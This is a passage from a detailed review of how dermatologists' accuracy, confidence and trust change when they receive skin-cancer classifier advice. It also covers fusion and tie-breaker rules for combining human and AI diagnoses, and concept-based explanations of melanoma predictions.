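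The dermatologists' ability to judge when to trust the classifier appears from the study's figures to have contributed little to the improvement, although Maron and colleagues partly credit it. The dermatologists changed their answer in 43% of all disagreements with the classifier. If they had done so at that rate whether the classifier was right or wrong, accuracy would still have risen by about 7 points instead of 8.6, because the classifier was right in 27 of every 37 disagreements.

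Wrong advice also affected dermatologists' confidence when it didn't change their answers. When the classifier made the same mistake as the dermatologist, the dermatologist's average confidence rose from 62% to 70%. A more confident doctor might be less likely to ask a colleague or order a biopsy.

The dermatologists' accuracy fell by about 22 points on the images that the classifier got wrong, much more than the median loss of 6.3 points in the 155-reader experiment. This is surprising because the injected errors carried the high percentages that the network had given to correct diagnoses, whereas the real errors usually came with low confidence. One likely reason is that a diagnosis picked at random from seven is often implausible, so a reader can dismiss a suggestion of dermatofibroma if the lesion looks nothing like one. When the only options are melanoma and nevus, the wrong answer is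 always plausible. Real errors also tend to occur on ambiguous images, where readers have less reason to reject the advice.

The two experiments used different readers, tasks and images, so comparing them cannot show whether real or injected errors mislead people more. Researchers would need to give the same readers both kinds of error. Until they do, the loss from random injected errors is a poor estimate of the worst that faulty advice can do. It applies best to failures that leave the confidence figures looking normal, such as a network's high-confidence answer about a disease it was not trained on. Tschandl and colleagues wanted to imitate this fault, among others.

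### Calculating the gain and the loss

Whether advice helps on average depends on how often readers correct a mistake and how often they abandon a right answer:

Change in accuracy = (share first wrong × AI accuracy × rate of adopting right advice) − (share first right × AI error rate × rate of abandoning a right answer)

In the 302-reader experiment, 63.6% of the first answers were right, and the network's overall accuracy was 80.3%. Suppose that readers adopt right advice 60% of the time and abandon a right answer 25% of the time. These two rates are only illustrations. The change is then:

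(0.364 × 0.803 × 0.60) − (0.636 × 0.197 × 0.25) = 0.175 − 0.031 = 0.144

Readers gain about 14 percentage points. They correct mistakes on 17.5% of the images and introduce new ones on 3.1%.

Setting the change to zero gives a break-even accuracy of about 42% for these readers, below which the advice does net harm. A classifier that is wrong more often than right can therefore still help them, because they reject much of its bad advice. More accurate readers need a more accurate classifier to benefit. With the same two rates, a reader who is right 85% of the time breaks even at an AI accuracy of 70% and gains only 3 percentage points from a classifier that is 80.3% accurate.

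The formula assumes that human and AI errors are independent, meaning that readers are equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. If both tend to fail on the same images, the AI can correct fewer of the readers' mistakes, but it can also mislead them on fewer images they would have got right. The next table changes only the overlap in errors from the example.

| Where the AI's errors fall | Reader wrong, AI right | Reader right, AI wrong | Change in accuracy |
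|---|---|---|---|
| Only on images the reader first gets right | 36.4% | 19.7% | +16.9 points |
| Independently of the reader's errors | 29.2% | 12.5% | +14.4 points |
| Only on images the reader first gets wrong | 16.7% | 0% | +10.0 points |

Each additional percentage point of cases that the reader and the AI both get wrong removes one point from the cases where only the AI is right and one point from those where only the reader is right. The gain from advice then shrinks by the difference between the rate at which readers adopt right advice and the rate at which they abandon right answers, which is 0.35 points here. If the two rates were equal, the overlap in errors would not affect the gain.

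The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' experiment came close to that. Their errors overlapped with the classifier's, since they were initially wrong on about 44% of the images it got wrong and 33% of those it got right. But the overlap hardly affects the calculated gain because their two rates were similar, at 46% and 39%. The formula gives a gain of 8.6 points if the errors are independent and 8.5 points with the actual shares. The observed gain was 8.6 points.

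A more serious limitation is that the 42% break-even point treats the two rates as fixed, assuming that people would keep following a poor classifier as readily as a good one. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which the advice suddenly dropped from 80% to 20% correct. The share of good moves fell from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five trials, then recovered only to 32.8% over the following five as the players began to adapt.

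### Dermatologists who seldom changed their answer

A later experiment with dermatologists produced much lower rates. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience. Each rated 24 lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could then change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five images. The AI's ratings were always 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so wrong advice looked as confident as right advice.

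Accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The dermatologists adopted correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and abandoned a correct answer in 82 of 569 (14%). At those rates, the break-even accuracy from the formula is about 72%, not far below the 79% the experimenters set for the AI.

The scoring explains part of this apparent stubbornness. On average, the dermatologists moved their ratings about a tenth of the way towards the AI's. Someone who rates a melanoma at 20 and sees advice at 80 would move to 26, which still counts as benign, so the recorded answer would not change. A rating between 41 and 60 counted as wrong for every lesion, which makes the results hard to compare with those of a simple choice between melanoma and nevus.

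The five images with wrong advice were harder than the others, which may partly explain why the dermatologists abandoned right answers more often than they adopted right advice. Their first answer was right in 51% of cases with wrong advice, compared with 67% when the advice was right. On harder images, more of the ratings probably lay near the cutoff, where a small shift is enough to change the answer. Küper and colleagues had picked the images at random, but five images can easily be unrepresentative. Liu calculates that accuracy on these images fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. The dermatologists had therefore made most of the mistakes before seeing any advice, and a researcher who didn't compare first and final answers could have wrongly blamed the AI for all of them.

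Dermatologists with up to five years of experience improved by 0.7 points, and those with more experience improved by 1.1.

### Does the trust needed to benefit make people vulnerable?

Tschandl and colleagues infer from their experiment that readers who build enough trust in AI to benefit from it are also vulnerable when it fails. The inference is plausible, but they did not measure trust, and their published results do not show whether the readers who gained most from the real percentages also lost most from the altered ones. It may also be reasonable for readers to follow a usually reliable adviser even if it occasionally misleads them.

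Küper and colleagues tested the link more directly with a trust questionnaire. Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to adopt correct advice and less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, which is consistent with the inference. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these behaviours, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. Participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so following the AI may have led some of them to report trusting it.

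Küper and Krämer had used the same design with 244 people classifying paintings. In Liu's reanalysis, the participants who stayed most accurate when the advice was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (correlation −0.42). The pattern was weaker among the dermatologists, who followed little of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which researchers built up trust by giving 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every group received the ten correct suggestions first, so the results cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

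Sources or explanations that accompany advice can also help when the advice is right and harm when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians written dermatology questions, without lesion images, and a language model's answers with cited sources. The wrong answers were the model's own errors rather than planted ones. When the model was right and physicians had first been wrong, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they judged at least one source to support it, and in 34% if they did not. When the model was wrong and they had first been right, they abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model, compared with 2 of 25 otherwise. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already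 persuaded them. Wrong predictions also harmed lay people's judgments of lesions more when an explanation accompanied them.

Readers could benefit from good advice without being misled by bad advice if they could tell the two apart, and the AI's low confidence scores on its real errors are one clue they can use. In all these experiments, however, people used such clues imperfectly, and greater willingness to follow the AI mostly increased both the gains and the losses.

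### Warnings and practice

Telling people how often the AI is wrong does not by itself prevent over-reliance. The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' experiment knew the classifier's error rate and still abandoned 39% of their correct answers when it contradicted them. But because all of them knew the error rate, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without knowing it.

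Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared different introductions to a skin lesion classifier in 418 people from the United Kingdom. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the classifier's output. This group's trust ratings for individual predictions differed somewhat from those of people who saw no examples, but their general trust in the system did not differ reliably after the researchers adjusted for earlier attitudes and knowledge. Participants rated their trust and the AI's accuracy but did not diagnose the lesions, so the experiment does not show whether the warning would have prevented a wrong diagnosis.

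Outside dermatology, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with invented tissue samples and diseases. Warnings reduced the extent to which people adopted a biased AI's mistakes, but participants had no prior knowledge to check the advice against, whereas a dermatologist would. Liu found that a tutorial in a logical reasoning task made people better at estimating their own performance but barely changed their accuracy when the advice was wrong (−1.4 points, with an interval from −8.9 to 6.0).

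Practice with feedback might work better, but the evidence from skin lesions is slight. Maron and colleagues gave the dermatologists their results halfway through the session with AI. Before this feedback, the dermatologists adopted correct advice in 39% of the cases where they had been wrong. Afterwards they did so in 52%, but the difference could be due to chance. They showed no similar improvement in resisting wrong advice, abandoning about two in five correct answers in both halves, based on approximate counts.

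Wrong advice may also mislead people more when they see it before forming their own opinion. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Lay people and primary care physicians alike did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion first. In the experiments by Tschandl, Maron and Küper, readers always recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the advice. Software that displays its result as soon as a doctor takes the picture could therefore mislead more often than those experiments suggest.

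## Combining dermatologist and AI judgments without interaction

In the studies below, dermatologists and a classifier judge the same image separately, and a rule combines their answers. Because the dermatologists never see the classifier's answer, they cannot be misled when it is wrong. They also don't have to decide when to trust it, which readers in the advice experiments did poorly. Instead, the rule has to resolve disagreements using only how accurate each side usually is and how certain each was about the image.

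### Averaging, weighting and multiplying

Suppose half the lesions in a set are melanomas and the rest are benign. A dermatologist with 80% sensitivity and specificity calls one lesion a melanoma, and an AI with 85% sensitivity and specificity calls it benign. The probability that the lesion is a melanoma is 80% given only the dermatologist's answer and 15% given only the AI's.

The simplest rule is to average the two probabilities, which gives 47.5%. A weighted average can give more weight to the more confident party. Weights proportional to the two confidence levels, 80 and 85, produce a result of 46.5%. The weights can also be based on each party's past accuracy.

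Another rule multiplies likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the frequency of an answer among melanomas divided by its frequency among benign lesions. The dermatologist answers "melanoma" for 80% of melanomas and 20% of benign lesions, a ratio of 4. The AI's answer is "benign" for 15% of melanomas and 85% of benign lesions, a ratio of 0.176. The odds before anyone looks at the image are even, or 1, so:

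Odds of melanoma = 1 × 4 × 0.176 = 0.706

Probability of melanoma = 0.706 / 1.706 = 41%

This calculation requires the two parties' errors to be independent, both among melanomas and among benign lesions.

The rules differ most when both parties agree. If both answer "melanoma", averaging gives 82.5%, which is less certain than the AI alone. Multiplying gives odds of 4 × 5.67, or a probability of 96%, because two independent answers that match are stronger evidence than one. Multiplying also keeps the starting odds separate, so the rule can be adjusted for how common melanoma is in a given clinic. If only one lesion in 20 is a melanoma, the same agreement gives 54%, and the original disagreement gives 4%.

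In the example with even odds, however, merging doesn't make the yes-or-no answer more accurate. Because the AI's likelihood ratios are always stronger, the merged probability always falls on the AI's side of 50%, and the final answer is right 85% of the time, the same as the AI alone. The dermatologist's dissent does raise the probability of melanoma from 15% to 41%, which could justify a biopsy. But to be right more often than the AI, a rule needs further information that can outweigh the AI's answer, such as how certain each party is about the particular lesion, or a second reader's judgment.

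### A small gain over the network alone

Hekler, Utikal and colleagues (2019), in *Superior skin cancer classification by the combination of human and artificial intelligence*, used certainty in this way. They trained a network on dermoscopic images from five diagnostic categories. The network and 112 dermatologists from 13 German university hospitals then independently classified 300 lesions with biopsy results. Titus Brinker, one of the researchers, believed it was the first study in digital skin diagnostics to combine the decisions of dermatologists and AI (quoted in Campen, 2019, *‘Man With Machine’ Approach to Diagnosing Skin Cancer Lesions*).

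The researchers used gradient boosting to learn the weights. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the trees before it. It took account of how certain each decision was, so it could learn, for instance, to favour a confident dermatologist over an uncertain network. The dermatologists' own results in this table come from Salinas and colleagues.

| | Dermatologists | Network | Combination |
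|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among five categories | 42.94% | 81.59% | 82.95% |
| Sensitivity for malignant lesions | 66% | 86.1% | 89% |
| Specificity for malignant lesions | 62% | 89.2% | 84% |

The combination was 40 percentage points more accurate than the dermatologists but only 1.36 points more accurate than the network, or about four more correct diagnoses in 300. Using the network alone would have produced almost all of the improvement over the dermatologists.

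In classifying lesions as malignant or benign, the combination caught more cancers than the network alone but raised more false alarms, and its balanced accuracy was about one point lower. Hekler and colleagues therefore compared the two at the same sensitivity of 89%, where specificity was 84% for the combination and 81.5% for the network. This fairer comparison favours the combination, but the confidence interval for its specificity runs from 77.4% to 90.6%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

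The dermatologists were right much less often than the network, so they had little to add, but the merged answers were no less accurate than the network's alone. In Maron and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists who saw the classifier's answers ended up eight points below it. The two experiments set different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Groups of readers and the network

Tschandl and colleagues found a larger gain when they combined the network's output with the answers of several readers. They took 600 images that at least three readers had diagnosed and simulated small groups by drawing three to five of the answers at random, 30 times for each image. The group's diagnosis was the most common answer. To include the network, they averaged each disease's share of the votes with the network's probability for that disease.

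| Who diagnoses | Correct |
|---|---|
| A single reader | 64.8% |
| A group of three to five readers | 73.7% |
| The network | 76.9% |
| A group and the network | 81.0% |

Suppose three of five readers choose nevus and two choose melanoma, while the network gives melanoma 70% and nevus 20%. Averaging the readers' vote shares with the network's probabilities gives 55% for melanoma and 40% for nevus, so the combined diagnosis is melanoma even though a narrow majority of readers chose nevus. The network could not have changed a unanimous diagnosis, because a diagnosis with all the votes has an average of at least 50%.

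For the same reason, this rule does not help a dermatologist working alone. One reader's answer counts as 100% of the votes, so that reader's diagnosis always has the highest average unless the network is completely certain of another. The 81.0% figure therefore applies to a panel combined with a network. Averaging could change a single reader's answer only if the reader stated a degree of confidence, as in Hekler and colleagues' method.

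The combination outperformed the network by 4.1 points, about three times the gain in the German study. One likely reason is that the groups were nearly as accurate as the network. Pooling the readers' judgments had already removed many individual errors, since readers who make different mistakes tend to outvote each other's.

### A second dermatologist as tie-breaker

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for yes-or-no decisions that is cheaper than using a panel for every lesion. One person and the AI judge the case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

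Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If all errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability:

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first dermatologist and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees with that one. If each dermatologist is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, the combined diagnosis is right 91.2% of the time. The first dermatologist and the AI disagree on 29% of lesions, so each lesion needs 1.29 dermatologists on average. A majority vote among three dermatologists, where the third sees only the lesions on which the first two disagree, would be right 89.6% of the time and need an average of 2.32 dermatologists per lesion.

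Berger and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of existing diagnoses. In one, 157 dermatologists had diagnosed 100 dermoscopic images, and in the other, 145 dermatologists had diagnosed 100 ordinary photographs. Each set of images contained 20 melanomas. They trained their own classifier on more than 58,000 other images and ran the rule with every possible pair of dermatologists. On the dermoscopic images, the rule was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote (95% interval 7.9 to 12.9).

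Some of that advantage may come from the classifier's cutoff, which the researchers chose to maximize overall accuracy. In a set that is 80% benign, this favors cutoffs that diagnose melanoma less often. But that doesn't explain the whole advantage, because at least one cutoff gave both more true positives and fewer false positives than the majority vote.

The classifier alone was still more accurate than the tie-breaker rule in both skin datasets and in the four datasets from other fields. On this evidence, the rule can improve on human decisions while keeping people involved.

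In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the same rule with ordinary AI advice in the ten datasets they reanalysed. The rule was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. However, it required a second person's judgment in 22% to 49% of cases, whereas ordinary AI advice involved only one person. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of keeping the judgments independent from the benefit of adding a person.

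When the AI was right and the first person wrong, advised people switched to the right answer in 34% of cases, whereas an independent tie-breaker chose it in 71%. Advised people were reluctant to give up an answer they had already committed to, and tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, advised people kept the right answer in 80% of cases, while tie-breakers chose it in only 47%. The tie-breaking rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Hiding the AI's answer stops it from influencing people, but its mistakes can still affect the result as votes, and on the cases the AI got wrong, the rule was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advice.

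### Shared errors

The 47% figure is also evidence that people and AI fail on the same cases. Tie-breakers were right in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and 47% of those where it was wrong. If human and AI errors were independent, these rates would be equal, so the cases the AI got wrong must have been harder for people too.

Agreement between the dermatologist and the AI is weaker evidence when their errors overlap. In the earlier two-party example, suppose the AI errs only on lesions that the dermatologist also gets wrong. They then agree on 95% of lesions and are both right on 80%, so when both answer "melanoma", the probability of melanoma is 84% (80/95). The multiplication rule would still give 96%, and a doctor who relied on it would be far too confident.

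Shared errors can also cancel the benefit of a tie-breaker. Berger and colleagues measure the overlap with Cohen's kappa. Here a kappa of 0 means that two judges are right or wrong together only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance, and higher values mean more overlap. Their formulas give these results for dermatologists at 80% and an AI at 85%, if every pair has the same kappa with the first dermatologist:

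| Kappa | Dermatologist, AI and tie-breaker | Majority of three dermatologists | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.2% | 89.6% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 87.6% | 86.1% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 84.6% | 83.5% | 85% |

Each judge's accuracy is the same in all three rows. At a kappa of 0.4, adding the two dermatologists' judgments to the AI's no longer improves accuracy. In both skin datasets, dermatologists' answers correlated more closely with each other than with the classifier's, so a classifier is more useful as an extra vote than a third dermatologist of equal skill.

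Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for images that both AI and dermatologists misdiagnose. They trained five types of network on a public collection of dermoscopic images and found that all five misclassified the same images more often than expected by chance. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 control images that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis (kappa) was 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the difficult ones, barely better than chance. They also agreed less with each other on the difficult images, with a kappa of 0.275 compared with 0.456 on the controls.

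This design compares only images that every network got wrong with images that every network got right, so it exaggerates how much dermatologists' and networks' errors would overlap on an ordinary mix of lesions. Some of the reference diagnoses may also be wrong, in which case correct answers from dermatologists and networks would count as shared errors. Cino and colleagues call poor image quality a primary cause of the failures, but the dermatologists reported trouble with blurred or low-quality pictures in only 18 of the 270 images. Even if all 18 were in the difficult group, they would account for less than 10% of it. Most of these lesions probably look like other conditions, and no rule for combining opinions about the same picture can supply the missing information.

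### Responsibility, staffing and what the image leaves out

Merging judgments makes it less clear who is responsible for a diagnosis. If the votes are split and the network is confident enough, an average can select a disease that nobody on the panel chose. The tie-breaker rule avoids this because at least one person has always chosen the final answer. Berger and colleagues argue that this preserves human accountability, but it does so only in a limited sense. A doctor who never sees the AI's output cannot check it for obvious faults, and the first doctor may have to treat a patient according to a diagnosis they rejected. Someone would still need the authority to overrule the result.

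Extra readers are also hard to find because human raters, unlike software, "cannot be cloned", as Tschandl and colleagues remark. The tie-breaker rule reduces the need for them, and a clinic could reserve its most experienced dermatologist for disagreements, which was also the best use of skill in Berger and colleagues' data. People of every ability did better with an average or strong tie-breaker than with AI advice, but worse with a weak one. A hospital department could organize this more easily than a general practitioner with a patient in the room. The rule might work slightly less well in practice than in the simulations, because a real tie-breaker would know the case was disputed.

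The objection that clinicians know things the image does not show is partly an argument for combining their judgments with the AI's. In CME30's *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of skin lesions is superior to humans*, Philipp Tschandl points out that physicians usually examine the whole patient and consider age, personal risk and how long the lesion has been there. A dermatologist with this information should make different mistakes from a network that has only the picture, and combining judgments helps most when the mistakes differ. But a tie-breaker who receives only the picture also lacks this information.

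The existing studies can't show how large that benefit would be. A systematic review by Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues covered 19 comparisons of classifiers and clinicians and found that almost all used highly artificial settings with single images of the lesion. A fusion rule trained on such data weights the dermatologist's judgment based on diagnoses made without seeing the patient. That weight would probably be too low in a clinic, where dermatologists are more accurate, and the rule would need retraining on in-person diagnoses.

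## Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Dermatologists who see AI advice have to decide whether to follow it, and in the experiments above they often decided wrongly. Developers add explanations partly to help with that decision. A dermatologist who learns that a melanoma diagnosis is based on grey patterns near the lesion's edge can look for those patterns and reject the advice if they are missing.

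### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. One common method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), works with a late layer of the network's filters. Each filter in that layer produces a coarse map of where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for melanoma, for example, would change if the values in a map rose slightly, and uses the average as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

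heat at a point = max(0, w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + …)

A₁ is the first filter's response at that point, and w₁ is that filter's weight. Suppose there are two filters, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. If their responses at a point are 4 and 1, the heat there is 1.8. If the responses are 1 and 4, the sum is −0.3, so the point stays blank.

A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their features mattered. If a network classifies a lesion as melanoma and the heatmap highlights the lower left corner, a dermatologist who finds irregular vessels there will probably assume that they led to the diagnosis. But the network may have responded to a colour or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. They warn that it encourages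 confirmation bias, because people fill the gap with the reason they expected to find. If the highlighted region contains nothing of diagnostic interest, the heatmap gives the dermatologist no reason for the diagnosis.

According to the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, some kinds of heatmap can change substantially after small changes to the image, and Grad-CAM may mark a broad region instead of a particular structure. Heatmaps are popular partly because developers can apply them to a trained network without collecting new data. A 2022 review cited by Chanda and colleagues found 29 studies of explanations for dermoscopic images, and 27 of them used methods applied after training, most often heatmaps or similar-image retrieval.

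### A network that predicts features first

A concept-based explanation names and locates the visual features that dermatologists themselves use. To produce such explanations, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues compiled a list of ten features that suggest melanoma and eight that suggest a nevus. These are some of them:

| Suggests melanoma | Suggests a nevus |
|---|---|
| Thick or branched pigment lines | Only one pattern and one colour |
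| Grey patterns | Symmetrical patterns or colours |
| Vessels of several shapes | Vessels of one shape |
| Radial lines around part of the edge | Radial lines around the whole edge |
| On palms and soles, parallel lines on the skin ridges | On palms and soles, parallel lines in the furrows |

Fourteen dermatologists then marked these features in 3,611 HAM10000 images, which showed 1,981 melanomas and nevi with a tissue diagnosis. One annotated every image, and the other 13 each annotated 200 to 300 lesions, so at least two people judged each lesion. A feature counted as present if any annotator had chosen it. The annotators knew the true diagnosis. This kept misdiagnoses out of the training data, but it may also have led annotators to find features that fitted the diagnosis.

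The network learned to predict the features instead of the diagnosis. A fixed rule then classified the lesion as melanoma if the network detected at least two melanoma features. The researchers chose two because it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, and dermatologists use a similar threshold with a common checklist. A reader can therefore see how the diagnosis follows from the features, but how the network detects a feature such as "grey patterns" from the pixels is as hard to follow as in any other network.

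Training also had to teach the network where the features were. It minimized a combined error:

total error = error in the features + 10 × error in their locations

The location error is larger when the Grad-CAM map for a feature overlaps less with the region the dermatologists outlined. The method still relies on heatmaps, but each one corresponds to a named feature, and training pushes it towards the place where a dermatologist saw that feature.

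On the test images, the network had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same type. Chanda and colleagues conclude that explanations need not reduce accuracy. But with about 200 test images, each figure is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a modest loss. The training clearly changed which pixels mattered to the network. On average, the heat inside the lesion was 35.9 times as strong as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network.

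The researchers also compared the network's features with those that clinicians chose for the same images. They used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the number the network chose plus the number the clinician chose. If a clinician chooses grey patterns and black dots, and the network chooses grey patterns and white lines, the coefficient is 2 × 1 / 4, or 0.5. The average was 0.27 between the network and clinicians, and 0.28 between one clinician and another. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment. The network matched clinicians about as well as they matched each other, but clinicians often gave different reasons for the same lesion.

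### What the reader sees

The dermatologists who advised on the design rejected the usual rainbow-coloured heatmap because it hid the lesion, forcing them to switch between two images. The team instead drew a white outline around the most influential region for each feature and left the rest of the image clear. They added text naming the feature and stating whether the evidence for it was strong or weaker.

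The cutoff for strong evidence was a probability of 0.7. Raw network outputs tend to be overconfident, so the team first adjusted them to better match how often the network was right. If no feature reached 0.7, the screen outlined the most probable one.

A dermatologist could thus check whether the named feature was present, whether it was in the outlined place, and how strong the evidence supposedly was. Because all this information appeared together, the experiment cannot show which part had an effect.

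### Higher confidence with little change in accuracy

Between July and December 2022, 116 clinicians completed the reader study: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a specialist nurse. Each diagnosed seven melanomas and seven nevi, plus one repeated image to measure consistency. They first worked without AI, choosing features from the list and outlining them. At least two weeks later they saw the same images with the AI's diagnosis, and at least two weeks after that, with the same diagnosis and its explanation. The researchers told them the AI's sensitivity and specificity, but not that the images were the same.

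The clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI and 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. Of the 109 who could be compared, 77 improved. Adding explanations raised balanced accuracy to 73.2%, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 scored the same.

| | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanation |
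|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the AI's decision, from 1 to 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, but on the ten-point scales both averages rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3.5%. (The averages in the table combine the scores reported for more and less certain predictions.) The larger percentages are apparently averages of the percentage change on each image, which give a lot of weight to increases from low scores. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the average rating stays at 3, but the average percentage change is +25%. The increases were statistically significant but much smaller than the headline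 figures suggest.

The clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when it explained its diagnoses using named features. Overall agreement rose by a statistically significant 2.4 points. Agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so the explanations may not have increased over-reliance.

Because the AI was right on about 81% of the images, these figures imply that agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to 82%. Across all images, clinicians would have gained about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy from following more good advice and lost 0.9 from following more bad advice. This calculation is rough, but it fits the small change in accuracy. If explanations had helped clinicians tell good advice from bad, agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses should have fallen.

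### When confidence helps

The reported increase in confidence covers right and wrong diagnoses together, so dermatologists may have become more certain of either or both. Greater certainty may spare the patient an operation when a dermatologist correctly recognizes a harmless mole, but a dermatologist who mistakes a melanoma for a mole and feels more certain may send the patient home without a biopsy.

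In the 2024 experiment, explanations did not lead clinicians to trust well-supported predictions more than doubtful ones, which would have been their most useful effect. Average trust was 6.95 when the AI had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it did not, even though the text stated the difference. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly higher when the evidence was strong, averaging 7.82 compared with 7.69 when it was not.

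Trust depended much more on whether the clinician agreed with the AI, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also higher if the AI named the features that the clinician had chosen months earlier, though the correlation was weak (0.23). People may trust an explanation because it repeats their own reasoning. This is sensible if their reasoning is good, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that the clinician and the AI share.

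For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). The network's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma, because one annotator had chosen this label for most nevi. Many participants disagreed with this explanation. It is also a poor one, since it is a conclusion about the lesion and doesn't identify a structure to look for.

Chanda and colleagues consider the higher confidence and trust valuable even without higher accuracy. They argue that doctors are responsible for the diagnosis and have good reason to be cautious about a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. If explanations make doctors more willing to use AI, more patients will benefit from the improvement it brings to diagnosis. The results offer some support for this argument. The AI alone was right on 81% of the images and clinicians using it on about 73%,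 so following it more often would have raised their average score.

But that holds only where the AI is more accurate than the doctor, which a convincing explanation of one lesion can't establish. Ghassemi and colleagues, whose criticism Chanda and colleagues respond to, would rely on thorough testing instead of explanations. Many dermatologists also want test results. In the survey *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 91% of Australian respondents rated accuracy and performance figures as essential or highly important for trusting an AI tool, and 90.2% said the same about knowing its limitations. Only 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer.

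### Experience with dermoscopy

In the 2024 study, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain more from the explanations, but the correlation was only 0.20 (interval 0.02 to 0.37). Those who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained the most. The Vienna experiment with 302 readers found the opposite pattern for percentages, which helped the least experienced readers most. A plausible reason is that an explanation helps only people who know its vocabulary. For example, someone who can't reliably recognize vessels of several shapes can't check whether the AI is right about them.

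The largest decline was among clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy, who surprisingly had been the most accurate group with the AI's diagnosis alone. That high score may have been luck, and would then probably have fallen the next time with or without explanations. Or they may have done well because they mostly followed an AI that was more accurate than they were, and the explanations then gave them reasons to disagree with it. The published figures do not distinguish between these possibilities.

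### The eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison while recording where dermatologists looked. The 76 participants each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight nevi. They saw the AI's diagnosis in the first session, and in the second, on average three weeks later, they also saw its explanation. About 50 took part online with their own webcams, and 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker in a controlled setting.

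The team had modified the network so that it could also learn from images without annotated features. It outperformed an ordinary network on test images from the same sources as the training data (balanced accuracy of 86.5% versus 83.6%), but not on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data (76.9% versus 77.1%).

The modification also weakened the link between diagnosis and explanation. The 2024 network derived the diagnosis from the features by a fixed rule. The new one had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so it could in principle reach a diagnosis for another reason and still report a plausible feature. Readers still saw the feature presented as the cause. For example, a sample screen in the preprint by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) gives radial lines or finger-like projections around part of the edge as the reason the AI predicted melanoma.

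| Group | AI diagnosis | With explanation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| Webcam group | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
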